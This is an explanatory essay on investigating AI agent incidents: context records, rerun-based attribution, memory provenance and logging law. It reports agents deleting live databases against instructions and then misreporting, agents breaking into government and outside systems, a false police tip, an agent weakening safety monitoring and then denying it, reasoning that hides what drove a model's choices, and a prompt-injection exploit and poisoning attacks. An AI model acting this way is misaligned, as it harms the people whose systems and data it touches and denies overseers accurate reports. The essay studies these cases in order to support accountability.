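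If a law or an insurer required context records, zero-retention customers would probably ask for an exemption, with good reason. A hospital or law firm may have promised its own clients that no outsider will keep their files. A provider that stores requests from thousands of such customers would attract thieves, and the GDPR favours keeping less data. But a general exemption would remove the records where a mistake could do the most harm, and an operator could buy a zero-retention contract to make sure no second copy existed. Sensitive data doesn't always require immediate deletion. For American health records, Anthropic offers a separate arrangement based on encryption, access controls and audit logs.

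A narrower exemption could excuse the provider from keeping the content but still require proof of what it received. For each request, the harness would include a random salt, and the provider would return a signed hash of the salt and the full request, then delete everything. The operator would keep this receipt with its own encrypted copy of the content. If the operator later left the saved note out of its log, the items it produced would no longer match the signed hash. Anthropic already treats a similar diagnostic feature, which briefly keeps hashes of a request to compare with the next one, as compatible with zero retention. The customer would still have to insist on a receipt for every payment, and the operator's encrypted copy would be the only remaining copy of the content.

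## Does knowing what an agent read explain why it acted?

Even if the model provider's copy of Monday's payment request matches the operator's log, the investigator learns only what the model received, not whether any of it led to the payment. With today's agents, the investigator may be unable to establish even what the model received.

### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual Linux computer and performed a series of actions with it, from setup to ordinary conversations. After each action, they saved an image of the whole disk and used software to list every file that had been created, deleted, renamed or changed since the previous image. They filtered out the operating system's background activity. They read the program's source code to learn where to look, and compared the recovered data with what they had typed in.

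Besides the messages and tool calls, the transcripts contained any reasoning text the model provider had returned. Backup copies of the settings file showed how the agent's permissions had changed. When a user deletes a conversation, OpenClaw only renames the file, so its contents remain. But OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, and its list of sub-agent runs may lose an entry after an hour.

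But OpenClaw keeps no copy of the context it assembles for the model. The nearest substitute is a report that lists which files went into the system prompt and how many characters each contributed, but this report may be missing or may describe only the latest state. An investigator can partly rebuild an old version of a memory file from the agent's edits in the transcript, but the transcript doesn't show edits that a person made directly to the file. So if someone at the furniture maker had rewritten the note after the payment, the investigator might not be able to tell what it contained on Monday.

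This is the most direct evidence that the context record is missing in practice, although it covers only data on disk from one program on one operating system. The problem is probably wider. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds of AI evidence by how quickly they disappear. The assembled context disappears second fastest, after the working memory of the AI chips, and is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logs it.

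Gruber and Hilgert also couldn't get OpenClaw to behave identically twice, even when they fixed everything they could control. Asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of routine duties instead. They give three sources for this variation:

- The model picks its words partly at random, so the same context can lead to different tool calls.
- The context itself differs slightly between runs, because memory and workspace files change.
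- Outside services return different answers at different times.

A good context record would give the investigator the exact context and the services' answers, which would remove the second and third sources but not the first.

### Which evidence bears on which cause

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, system prompt and harness. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent met. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. (They use "cognitive" as a label for observable behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.) They then match each kind of evidence to the causes it can help identify, shown here in shortened form:

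| Evidence | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No | No |
| User's requests, emails, web pages | No | Yes | No |
| Logs from parts of the harness | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning text, responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes | No | No |
| Information about the tools | No | Yes | No |

A context record mainly fills the second row. That is enough to find a false account number in an email, but not a flaw in training that makes a model believe any message about a change of bank, because the email would look the same either way. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. No user's context would have revealed why, and OpenAI itself could only suggest that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial.

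Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's agent starts recommending a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and the documents, and its tests show that a suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The model provider has the training data and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples. A regulator who sees only the agent's outputs can show a harmful pattern but can't tell whether it came from the model or its inputs. Even the provider's methods are often approximate on large models, so they give indications rather than automatic proof.

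### Was the email present, or did it matter?

The record is almost enough by itself to show where a distinctive piece of text came from. A model is very unlikely to guess a long account number, so if the number appears in only one item of a complete context, it almost certainly came from that item. On Monday the number appears in two items, and the arrival times show that the email came first. This method doesn't work for the missing phone call, because a call that wasn't made leaves no text to match.

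To find out whether an item mattered, the investigator has to change the context and see whether the agent acts differently. In an example with invented numbers, the investigator reruns Monday's job from the start 50 times with the thief's email in the inbox, and the agent makes the wrong payment 41 times. In another 50 runs, the investigator replaces that email with the supplier's usual invoice, which has the old account number and no link. The agent makes the wrong payment once, after looking up the supplier's website on its own.

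The email therefore raised the rate of wrong payments from 2% to 82%. With 50 runs in each condition, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0% to 11% and 69% to 90%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the measured rates are right, at most 2 of every 82 wrong payments made with the email would have happened without it, so the email made the difference in at least 80, or about 98%. More reruns cannot rule out that Monday's payment was one of the other two.

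The result also depends on where the investigator restarts the run. Suppose the reruns begin just before the payment request, when the email and the web page are both in the context:

| Items left in that contain the false number | Wrong payments in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Email and page | 41 |
| Page only | 40 |
| Email only | 41 |
| Neither | 1 |

Removing either item alone changes almost nothing, so an investigator who removed one item at a time would conclude that neither caused the action. The email was decisive in the first test because an agent that never saw the link usually didn't open the page.

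The opposite error happens when two items are harmful only together. Suppose the agent pays the thief only if it has both the false number and the note about not telephoning. Removing either one lowers the rate by 80 percentage points, so adding the two effects gives 160 points, twice the true total.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids counting twice. It adds the items in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the rate. In the table, the email adds 80 points if it comes first (2% to 82%) and 2 points if it comes after the page (80% to 82%), so its share is 41. The page adds 78 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes after the email, so its share is 39. The shares sum to 80, the full rise from 2% to 82%. Shah (2026) tried this in *Causal Agent Replay* on a simulated process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The two steps received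 0.44 and 0.45, a third step received about zero, and the sum was 0.909 against a true value of 0.91.

But the shares don't show whether blocking one item would prevent the payment. Two items that each suffice get 41 and 39 points, and two items that are harmful only together get 40 each, yet blocking one item prevents the payment only in the second case. The investigator should therefore report the rate for every combination tested. Testing every possible combination takes many runs when there are many items. Monday's context had eight known items, which make 256 combinations, or 12,800 runs at 50 runs each, so practical methods test only a random sample.

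### Experiments on finding the source

Duplicates like the email and the page are common. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, checked 420 questions about long documents from two collections. In the main sample from one collection, 19.5% of the questions relied on a fact that the document stated again outside the official source. In financial reports, about half did. The researchers then took questions that four models had answered correctly and hid either the official source or every known copy of the fact. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the official source was hidden but not when every known copy was. Each model's figure rests on only 25 to 32 questions. Even hiding every known copy shows only that the answer depended on the fact, not which copy the model used.

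*Cited but Unused* (2026) measured how well deleting passages identifies the source of a claim, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. The paper also tested ContextCite, a well-known method that deletes random combinations of passages and fits a simple formula to the results. With 64 combinations per claim, it scored 0.507 on one model, indistinguishable from guessing. Deletion probably works poorly because the model can often produce the same claim from another passage or from what it learned in training.

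Asking what caused an agent's action may mean asking several questions at once. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an agent that cancels a flight. The booking number came from the customer's message, while the decision to cancel rested on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation. They wrote 1,396 audit questions, each about one aspect of one recorded action. Their method uses three small open models to estimate which earlier steps mattered, so it needs no access to the model that acted. It picked the right source for 64.5% of 1,041 test questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the general models they tried.

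These scores measure agreement with careful readers. GPT-5.6 proposed the correct answers, and people checked them against the transcripts. Liu and colleagues say the results don't establish causes inside the acting model and should support human judgement rather than replace it.

Other researchers start from a bad answer and look for the document that an attacker planted. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) deals with systems that search a document collection before they answer. When a user reports a wrong answer, a tracing system searches the collection for the texts responsible. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to narrow the search to the exact characters within a logged passage. According to the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), the tools that trace whole documents examine how high a text ranked in the search, how closely its meaning fits, and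 how sensitive the output is to it. Duplicates are a problem here too, because attackers create them on purpose, and removing one leaves the others in place. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues planted five false texts per question in a collection of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time.

A third group of experiments looks for the step where an agent went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a set of transcripts from failed teams of agents, in which people had marked the decisive mistake. Later papers used the same transcripts. *FALAT* (2026), which follows the dependencies between steps, has the best results here:

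| Method | Right step, teams designed by software | Right step, teams designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 23.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| *FALAT* | 46.0% | 29.1% |

The figures come from separate papers, so small differences between rows mean little. But even with the whole transcript available, the best method misses the marked step more often than it finds it. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal representations of the steps also only weakly separated root causes from other steps, so they trained a further program to sharpen the difference.

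### Influence is not the same as wrongdoing

A genuine invoice should influence a payment, since the agent needs the amount from it. Security tools that treat influence from outside text as a sign of attack can therefore mistake legitimate actions for attacks. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 sets of matched cases. In one version, a user asks for a transfer to Alice and gives her account number. In another, the agent looks up the number with a banking tool. The user wants the same transfer in both.

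Yet the influence score moved towards "attack" in all 24 sets when the number came from the tool, whichever of two models calculated the score. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing Alice with Mallory, whom the user had never approved. The score did react to real attacks, but an investigator couldn't tell from its size whether the user had authorised the action. To check that for Monday's payment, the investigator would have to compare the context record with the permission record.

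### Following influence through memory

The note about not telephoning is harder to investigate than the email because its own cause is in another run, three weeks earlier. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an agent approves a refund because its memory contains praise for an earlier refund. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) presents a system that tracks where each memory came from.

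The system signs every memory, adds its hash to a Merkle log, and lists the "parents", the items that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each link to a parent has a weight between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much that parent influenced the new memory. Each memory also has a risk level, from 0 for trusted material to 3 for material from outside. The level passes from parent to child by one rule:

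- risk of new memory = highest risk among the parents whose weight is above a threshold

Suppose the thief's first email has level 3, its link to the note has a weight of 0.8, and the threshold is 0.3. The note then also gets level 3, and the software can refuse a payment that relies on it. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives a chain of any length if every link's weight is above the threshold. They prove this link by link, showing that each such link passes on at least the level it received.

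The guarantee depends on the system having a complete list of a memory's parents and on the weights staying high enough. An AI judge that sets the weights may become less certain each time the agent rewrites a memory. In one test, the weights start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% at each step, so the fifth link's weight, 0.22, is the first below the threshold of 0.3. The warning then disappears, and by default the system treats the memory as trusted. The same happens if the agent leaves the outside source off the list of parents, or if an attacker lowers that source's weight to 0.2. Stricter settings close these gaps, but one also blocks legitimate actions based on a reminder that the user wrote directly.

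In scripted tests, checking signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of memory attack, while MemLineage stopped all three. With a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage, though with so few trials, the true success rate against MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

The scripted tests of the three attacks gave every parent in the context the full weight of 1. This version records what was present and assumes that all of it mattered, without estimating influence. That is a sensible rule for blocking payments, but an investigator who used it to explain a payment would have to blame everything in the agent's context.

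### What it takes to run Monday again

The reruns in the invented example assume that the investigator can recreate Monday's conditions. The log entry for the payment contains part of what is needed:

| What a rerun needs | In Monday's entry? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of the context | Hashes, with the text in the archive | The operator has deleted the text, or the provider keeps its own instructions secret |
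| Exact model version | Name and build, as the server reported them | The provider has changed or retired the model |
| Settings and harness version | Mostly | The random seed is missing, or the provider doesn't let customers set it |
| State of the tools | Only the answers the agent received | The rerun asks something new |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify the second row as a gap in the field. They want providers to supply a verifiable, timestamped link between an action and the model version and configuration that produced it. Without this link, an investigator may unknowingly test a different model from the one that paid the thief.

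Even with a perfect record, the tools are hard to reproduce in a rerun. If the agent telephones the supplier in a rerun, Monday's log contains no answer to that call, so the investigator has to invent one. The investigator also has to replace the bank with a simulation, because 50 reruns with a live connection could send the thief another €2.4 million. Shah also used simulated tools, and has checked the method's accuracy only on artificial processes with known causes.

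Restarting a run at an earlier step can also make that step appear to matter when it doesn't, because the agent makes all its later decisions again. Shah's remedy is to look for the last step at which a new decision still changes the result. On Monday this might be the payment request, because nothing the agent writes after the transfer can stop it. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead replaces a step and checks whether the failure becomes a success. This finds possible repairs, but a repair doesn't identify the cause, since a phone call to the supplier at almost any point would have prevented the payment.

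Shah notes that hosted models still vary at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model always choose the most likely next word, so an investigator can't rely on it to make the model deterministic. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change the order of additions. The tiny difference that results can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the text after that word then diverges.

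Engineers know how to make a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the order of operations. All 1,000 answers were then identical, though processing was slower. Shah found that a local model also replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. An operator that runs its own model can therefore have exact replay today, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to offer it.

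Exact replay would not by itself explain the payment, but it would be a good test of the record. If the same model, seed and logged context produced different words, the record would have to be wrong or incomplete. An operator that had left the saved note out of its log would probably fail this test, unless the note had not affected what the model wrote.

### Does the model's own reasoning give the cause?

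The provider may have returned only a summary of the model's reasoning, so even if Monday's text includes "the note confirms that no call is needed", the investigator may not have the full explanation for what the agent did. Gruber and Hilgert did, however, consider the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive.

A model's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

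Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller problem with ordinary questions, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. For example, they asked whether one thing was larger than another, and then whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered "yes" to both questions and argued plausibly for each answer. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself this way 13% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on did so 0.04% of the time. These models are now old, and the rates may not carry over to current ones.

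Training can also make an agent's reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which an agent planned in its reasoning to cheat on a programming test. Strongly penalizing such thoughts during training could lead a model to hide them and still misbehave. An investigator would therefore want to know how the provider trained the model before relying on its reasoning.

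The reasoning is most useful for choosing what to test. If it mentions the note, the investigator can remove the note and rerun the payment. The investigator still has to test the web page even if the reasoning doesn't mention it, because in Chen's experiment the reasoning left out most of the hints that changed an answer.

### Which questions the record can answer

The furniture maker may not need every answer to prevent another loss, because requiring a phone call about new accounts would work whichever item misled the agent. An insurer or a court may want to know more, and how much they can learn depends on what they have besides the record.

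| Question about the payment | What could answer it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Which item first contained the thief's account number? | The context record alone | Whether the record is complete |
| What had the agent read when it wrote the note? | The context record of the earlier run | Whether the operator kept that record |
| Could a document that was not in the context have affected the payment directly? | The context record alone, which would rule it out if complete | Indirect effects through summaries, memories or training |
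| How often would the agent have paid without the email? | Reruns on the same model | How closely the reruns match Monday's conditions |
| Would the email or the page have been enough alone? | Reruns with different combinations | Combinations that nobody tested |
| Did training make the model too trusting? | The provider's documents, training data and tests | Methods for large models are approximate |
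| Did the email cause this particular payment? | Nothing conclusive; reruns give a probability | Monday might have been one of the exceptions |
| What happened inside the model when it decided not to suggest a call? | No reliable method yet | Written reasoning may omit the real cause |

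## Would such a log have helped in incidents that have already happened?

The furniture maker's payment is an invented case, and it is easy to invent one in which a log matters. Real incidents are a fairer test. The same four questions apply to each of them:

- Was the content that the agent read missing from the evidence?
- Did anyone have reason to doubt that the logs were intact?
- What delayed discovery or disclosure?
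- Who lacked access to the records?

Companies rarely describe their logs in public, so some of the answers are inferences.

### An email that could make Copilot leak data

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security published *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, about a flaw its researchers had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email instructions to someone whose company used Copilot. If the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send private information to the attacker, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers.

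Because this was a demonstration by researchers, there was no theft to investigate. In a real attack, the email might still have been in the recipient's mailbox, but an investigator would have needed to know whether Copilot had read it before giving a particular answer. Copilot's audit records should have listed the email, but presumably without a warning, because Aim's email got past the prompt injection detector. The separate flaw that let Copilot's audit log omit files also had not yet been fixed.

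Microsoft's assurance about its customers is only as reliable as the records it searched, and the public accounts don't identify those records. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone had altered the records, but customers couldn't repeat the search. Aim reported the flaw in January and waited about five months for a complete fix before publishing, and a log would not have shortened that wait.

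### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing more without permission. According to his posts at the time, it deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then claimed that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried to restore it and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

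Lemkin discovered the loss quickly and made it public, and Replit did not dispute it. It is unclear whether the instruction to change nothing was still in the agent's context when it deleted the database. If the harness had dropped the instruction when compacting the conversation, Replit needed to fix the harness, but better compaction would not have helped if the instruction was still there and the model ignored it.

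Lemkin could see the conversation on the screen, but the model may have received something different. It isn't clear from public accounts whether Replit kept the full context. A context record would have shown what the model received, although Replit didn't need one to see that the agent should never have had access to the live database.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked. The model generated that explanation after the event and had just been wrong about the restore. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's own account.

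Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, lost a database in early 2026 and described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers and keeps a list of what it has created. The list was on Grigorev's old computer, so the agent began to create duplicates. Grigorev supplied an archive containing the old list and wanted the duplicates removed. The agent loaded the list, which also covered the live course platform, and ran the command that removes everything listed.

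An investigator who saw only the command might have thought it was a sensible way to clean up, but it was destructive because of a file the agent had loaded shortly before. A record of actions alone could have left this out. Grigorev had followed the session, though, and could reconstruct it without a special log, and nobody else's account was in dispute. The only thing Grigorev couldn't see was a surviving copy of the database, which Amazon's support staff found on their side and restored in about a day.

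### Three months from the Medicare breach to the prime minister's office

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It reached public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to Services Australia's Medicare site.

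| Australian dates in 2026 | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI found the breach only in a later review of billions of runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI's email waited in an inbox for tips from the public |
| 11 to 19 September | 8 days | Services Australia investigated before the news reached the prime minister's office |

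A transparency log would not by itself have shortened any of these periods. OpenAI evidently had some record of the run, since its review found the breach, but for weeks nobody recognised what it contained. The later delay was in telling others about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

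OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records or personal information, and it offered supporting evidence. This assurance came from the company whose agent had broken in, and it came 83 days after the event. No public report suggests that OpenAI altered anything.

If OpenAI had logged a hash of the run's transcript in June, under a checkpoint with outside witnesses, Services Australia could have checked that a transcript it received in September matched the one hashed in June. It would have needed its own server's records to check whether the transcript was complete. The published timeline doesn't show whether the agency had such records or whether the intrusion appeared in them.

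A complete list of the agent's requests might also have helped determine whether it reached other systems. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident potentially compromised three more government systems.

The log would be weaker evidence of when OpenAI first knew. The timeline shows only that its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. A witnessed entry from that day would prove that the document existed by then, but someone could have known earlier without writing it down.

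### A false tip that the police already had

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

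In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to remember someone in the area who matched the description.

Anthropic's record of what the model had read was useful here. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The page contained no description of the perpetrator. An investigator with only the tip could not have identified the gap in the instructions or ruled out the page as the source of the tip's description.

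Anthropic therefore had access to the content but was slow to find it. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, gives 28 September as the date of discovery, 72 days after the tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), although Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable.

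Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found their own copy of the tip in the website's records after Anthropic contacted them. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded. Each side held part of the evidence for 81 days, but nobody compared the two records because the police didn't know that the tip came from an AI model and Anthropic hadn't noticed that its model had sent one.

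The link-shortening cases suggest that context records should include both the address an agent requested and the final address it reached. A short link alone doesn't reveal its destination and might lead somewhere else a month later.

Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's report. The company doesn't name the organisations involved and leaves out some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons to keep the details from the public, but an independent investigator could still see them in confidence. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underlined the need for independent verification.

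### Could website owners have found out sooner?

Services Australia and the Philadelphia police were well placed to recognise the problem because they knew what people were supposed to do on their websites. An AI company could offer them a search like the one for certificates. After proving that they control a site, owners could look up which agents had submitted forms or downloaded restricted files there.

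Such a search could in principle have revealed the Medicare breach in June and the false tip in July. This is speculative, and it would have depended on the harness recording the right details. A list of every visit by an agent to a busy government website would be too long to read. An agent that breaks in may also describe its action as an ordinary download, so the company's software would have to recognise restricted files without relying on the agent's description.

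The owner would also have to use the service. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice an email about a break-in, and the police had no reason to investigate a tip marked as spam. The AI company could instead send an automatic message whenever an agent submits a form to a police or government website. This might work better than a search, and it wouldn't require a transparency log.

### Full transcripts and a wrong first explanation

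Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had transcripts of more serious incidents but missed one of them at first. During tests of hacking skills, Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July.

The scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity.

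The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing records for an outsider. A complete index of runs, with a field for internet access, might have exposed the gap in the first scan earlier, because staff could have compared the number of transcripts they searched with the number they should have searched. An ordinary database would be enough for this. A transparency log would matter only if METR had reason to suspect that Anthropic had removed runs from the index.

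Anthropic also explained the incidents wrongly despite having the transcripts. In July, the company wrote that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

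Anthropic had changed its view after closer reading, tests of the models' internal activity and reruns from different points in the transcripts. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic reran the model with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it acted much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

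Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model the results of individual tool calls without the rest of the conversation. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no single root cause in their training.

All of these tests required access to the model and the text it had received. An outsider with only hashes in a log could have confirmed that a transcript was genuine but could not have corrected the explanation. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. Its agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets staff share confidential information.

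### What each kind of record would have added

Every judgement in the table is an inference, because no public report fully describes the logs involved. "Plain transcript" means an ordinary internal record that includes the agent's context. "Outside access" means an affected party or an independent investigator can see the relevant records.

| Case | Plain internal transcript | Tamper-evident log | Outside access |
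|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Evidence of which answers drew on a malicious email | Little, unless a customer suspected Microsoft of changing records | Customers could have searched their own records |
| Replit | Whether the instruction was in the context when the agent deleted the database | Little, because both sides agreed on the main facts | Lemkin could have checked Replit's explanation |
| DataTalks.Club | The old list that made the command destructive | Nothing | Nothing on the cause, because Grigorev had followed the session |
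| Medicare | OpenAI had some record and used it to find the breach | Proof that evidence offered in September matched the record from June | Services Australia might have learned of the breach weeks earlier |
| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic had the instructions and the page | Proof that neither had changed since July | The police might have identified the tip's source earlier |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Material for the search and the reruns | A fixed count of runs, if Anthropic had logged them all | Collecting records for METR exposed the missed transcripts |

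In these cases, tamper-evidence would have added less than a good transcript or outside access. None of the public accounts accuses a company of altering its logs. The long delays came from slow notification and from transcripts that nobody had examined closely enough.

OpenAI was also slow to notice when another of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and someone had alerted the FBI. More careful monitoring would have helped more than a witnessed log.

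A tamper-evident log could still have changed how much outsiders believed the companies. Microsoft's statement about its customers and OpenAI's about patient records both depend on a lack of evidence in files that the company controls. A log would at least have prevented either company from changing those files without detection after it learned of the problem.

### The cases that stay hidden

These incidents can't show how often companies lose or alter their records, because good records helped make some of the incidents public. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing past runs, and Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident in saved transcripts. A run that left no transcript would not turn up in these searches. A company that had altered a transcript would have little reason to publish the incident, and outsiders might never learn of it.

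An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose records are missing or altered in 100 of 1,000 incidents, and 20% of the incidents with good records become public but only 2% of the others do. The public incidents would then include 180 with good records and 2 with bad ones. Bad records would account for 10% of all incidents but only about 1% of the public ones. Someone who picked five public incidents at random would have about a 95% chance of finding good records in all five.

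Five cases would be too few to settle much even if every incident were equally likely to become public. Five incidents chosen at random would then all have good records 59% of the time.

Companies have also kept quiet about incidents they knew of. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and that OpenAI confirmed this only after a Reuters story, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. According to a report in The Verge that Bot Mutiny summarises, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test, and Google did not disclose this until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. Both accounts show that public incidents are only part of the total, though neither alleges that anyone altered records.

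Tests on ordinary runs avoid much of this problem, because researchers don't have to wait for a company to disclose a failure. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records, which suggests that incomplete records may be much more common than the public incidents imply. This finding can't be used to estimate how often companies alter records on purpose.

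## Would it help hold anyone responsible?

Nobody knows how often operators alter their records, but one facing a claim for €48,200 would have a motive. The context record can help the furniture maker recover its money only if someone kept it, the furniture maker can obtain it, a court accepts it as evidence, and it shows that someone broke a duty, such as a promise to confirm new bank accounts by phone. A transparency log helps most in court, while the other steps depend on law, contracts and money.

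### Who has to keep a record?

The EU's AI Act contains explicit rules on AI logs, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit. An agent that pays a company's invoices would probably fall outside them, so the Act wouldn't require the operator to log anything about Monday's payment. Three articles apply to high-risk systems:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log has to cover events that help people spot risks and monitor the system in use.
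- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep those logs for at least six months.
- Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

The log-keeping duties in Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs each party controls. If the purchasing agent were high-risk, the software company would be its provider and the furniture maker its deployer. The furniture maker's duty would then have no practical effect, because the operator holds all the logs.

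These duties haven't started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them were due to begin. It kept the wording of the three articles but postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

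The European Commission's *Article 12* mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and even then requires logging only the inputs that produced a match. Some vendors of logging software nevertheless claim that it requires a log of every input. A cautious provider might still log the emails and web pages an agent reads, since reading a page with injected instructions is arguably an event that helps identify a risk. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the three articles specify no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They also warn that keeping logs for six months may not be long enough to capture an attack that someone builds up in small steps.

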